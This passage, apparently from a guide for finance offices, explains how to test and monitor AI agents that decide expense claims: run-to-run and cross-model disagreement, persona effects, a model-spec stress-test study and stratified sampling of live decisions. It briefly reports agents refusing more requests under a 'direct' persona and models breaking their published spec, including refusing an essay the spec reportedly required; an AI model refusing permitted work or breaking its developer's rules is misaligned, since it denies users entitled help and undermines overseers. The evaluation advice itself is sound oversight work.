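These figures aren't directly comparable with the 4.2%, because four models are less likely to agree than two runs. A fairer comparison is with pairs of models from different developers, which agreed in 26.7% of scenarios on average. Two runs of gpt-oss-120b therefore disagreed almost as often as two models from different developers. Some of the variation came from the simulated customer, whose replies also changed between runs.

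GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed in only 21.1% of scenarios. A company that replaces one OpenAI model with another could therefore change most of its decisions on ambiguous claims without changing its policy.

Extraverted and neurotic customers had only a very small advantage over agreeable ones, with correlations no stronger than 0.11. The agent's assigned persona made a clearer difference. In all four models, agents with a "direct" persona refused the most requests, and agents with a "very helpful" persona refused the fewest. An office that edits its AI's tone should check whether payouts change too, and should test polite and insistent versions of the same claim.

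In a comparison using 80 scenarios, adding a definite rule for each ambiguity raised the average policy-adherence score by 0.26 on a five-point scale. Clarifying the policy worked better than adding fixed constraints to the agent's prompt, because the constraints sometimes forced outcomes that contradicted the model's reasoning. Another model, GPT-5.4, assigned the scores, which measure how well the policy supported the answers rather than how often the agents agreed.

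Human experts disagreed too. Three of them marked the plausible outcomes for ten of the requests, and they differed on at least one outcome in nine. This suggests that much of the ambiguity is in the policy, although marking plausible outcomes isn't the same as deciding a claim. The experiment can't show whether human staff would be more consistent than the models.

In a smaller test with policies based on those of the airline Ryanair, GPT-5's outcome varied across three runs in 46 of 100 scenarios. The number fell to 23 when the researchers merged outcome labels with nearly the same meaning. An expense test should compare payments and actions, because two differently worded answers may both result in a €540 payment.

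### Use disagreement to find faulty clauses

If several models disagree about a claim, the policy behind it may need rewriting. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used this idea in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (2025) to look for faults in the specifications AI developers write for their models. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. In one, a user wanted to promise a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would cut costs by 50%.

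Twelve models answered the requests:

- **Anthropic:** the Opus versions of Claude 3 and 4, and the Sonnet versions of Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4
- **OpenAI:** GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini
- **Google and xAI:** Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Software scored each answer from 0, strongly against a value, to 6, strongly for it. The disagreement score was the larger of two standard deviations, one for each value:

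*D* = max(SD of scores for value 1, SD of scores for value 2)

More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement. The researchers then had three models judge whether the five OpenAI models had followed OpenAI's published Model Spec. All five broke it on 0.7% of the requests with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most. Some of these failures exposed contradictions in the Model Spec. For example, it required models to assume that users have good intentions, but also restricted dangerous information that a legitimate researcher might need.

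Disagreement between models helps identify rules to review, but it doesn't prove that a rule is faulty. Even in the group with the most disagreement, at least one OpenAI model passed in about 90% of cases. The judges also disagreed, with any two reaching the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time. Models can agree and still break a rule. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although Zhang and colleagues read the Model Spec as requiring them to present such views on request.

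A company can use the same method on a smaller scale. It can run last quarter's claims through three or four models, sort the claims by how far the payouts differ, and have the policy office read the clauses behind the top 20. It should also check a few claims where all the models agree.

The newest OpenAI model whose answers these studies tested, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025, and later models may do better or fail differently. The company should therefore test the exact model and prompt it plans to use, and repeat the test whenever either changes.

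### Check decisions in live use

Organizations have long used audits, escalation and precedent to control staff discretion, as Borkakoty and colleagues point out, but an AI agent may operate without these controls. The finance office can start by sampling the AI's decisions every month. The reviewer should decide each sampled claim before seeing the AI's answer, so that it doesn't influence her.

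A purely random sample will contain few difficult claims. Suppose the AI handles 2,000 claims a month, 200 of them for client visits. A random sample of 100 would include only about 10 client visits, so the office draws 50 from that group and 50 from the rest. It finds 5 errors among the client visits and 1 among the others. The estimated error rate for all claims is (0.10 × 200 + 0.02 × 1,800) / 2,000 = 2.8%. Dividing the 6 errors by the 100 sampled claims would overstate the rate at 6%, because client visits make up half the sample but only a tenth of all claims.

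The office should also record every answer that a person overturns, with the clause, the policy version and the reason. It should count rejected proposals separately from corrected payments, because only the payments reached an employee before someone caught the mistake. If corrections rise just after version 5 takes effect, the search index may still be returning version 4. If they rise after the model changes, the office can rerun its test set on the old and new models to see whether the new model is responsible.

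Complaints can reveal errors that the sample missed, but a low number of complaints doesn't show that errors are rare. Employees rarely report that the company paid them too much, and many won't dispute a missing €8. When a complaint succeeds, the office should find every other claim that the AI decided using the same text, correct those with the same error, and add the case to the test set.
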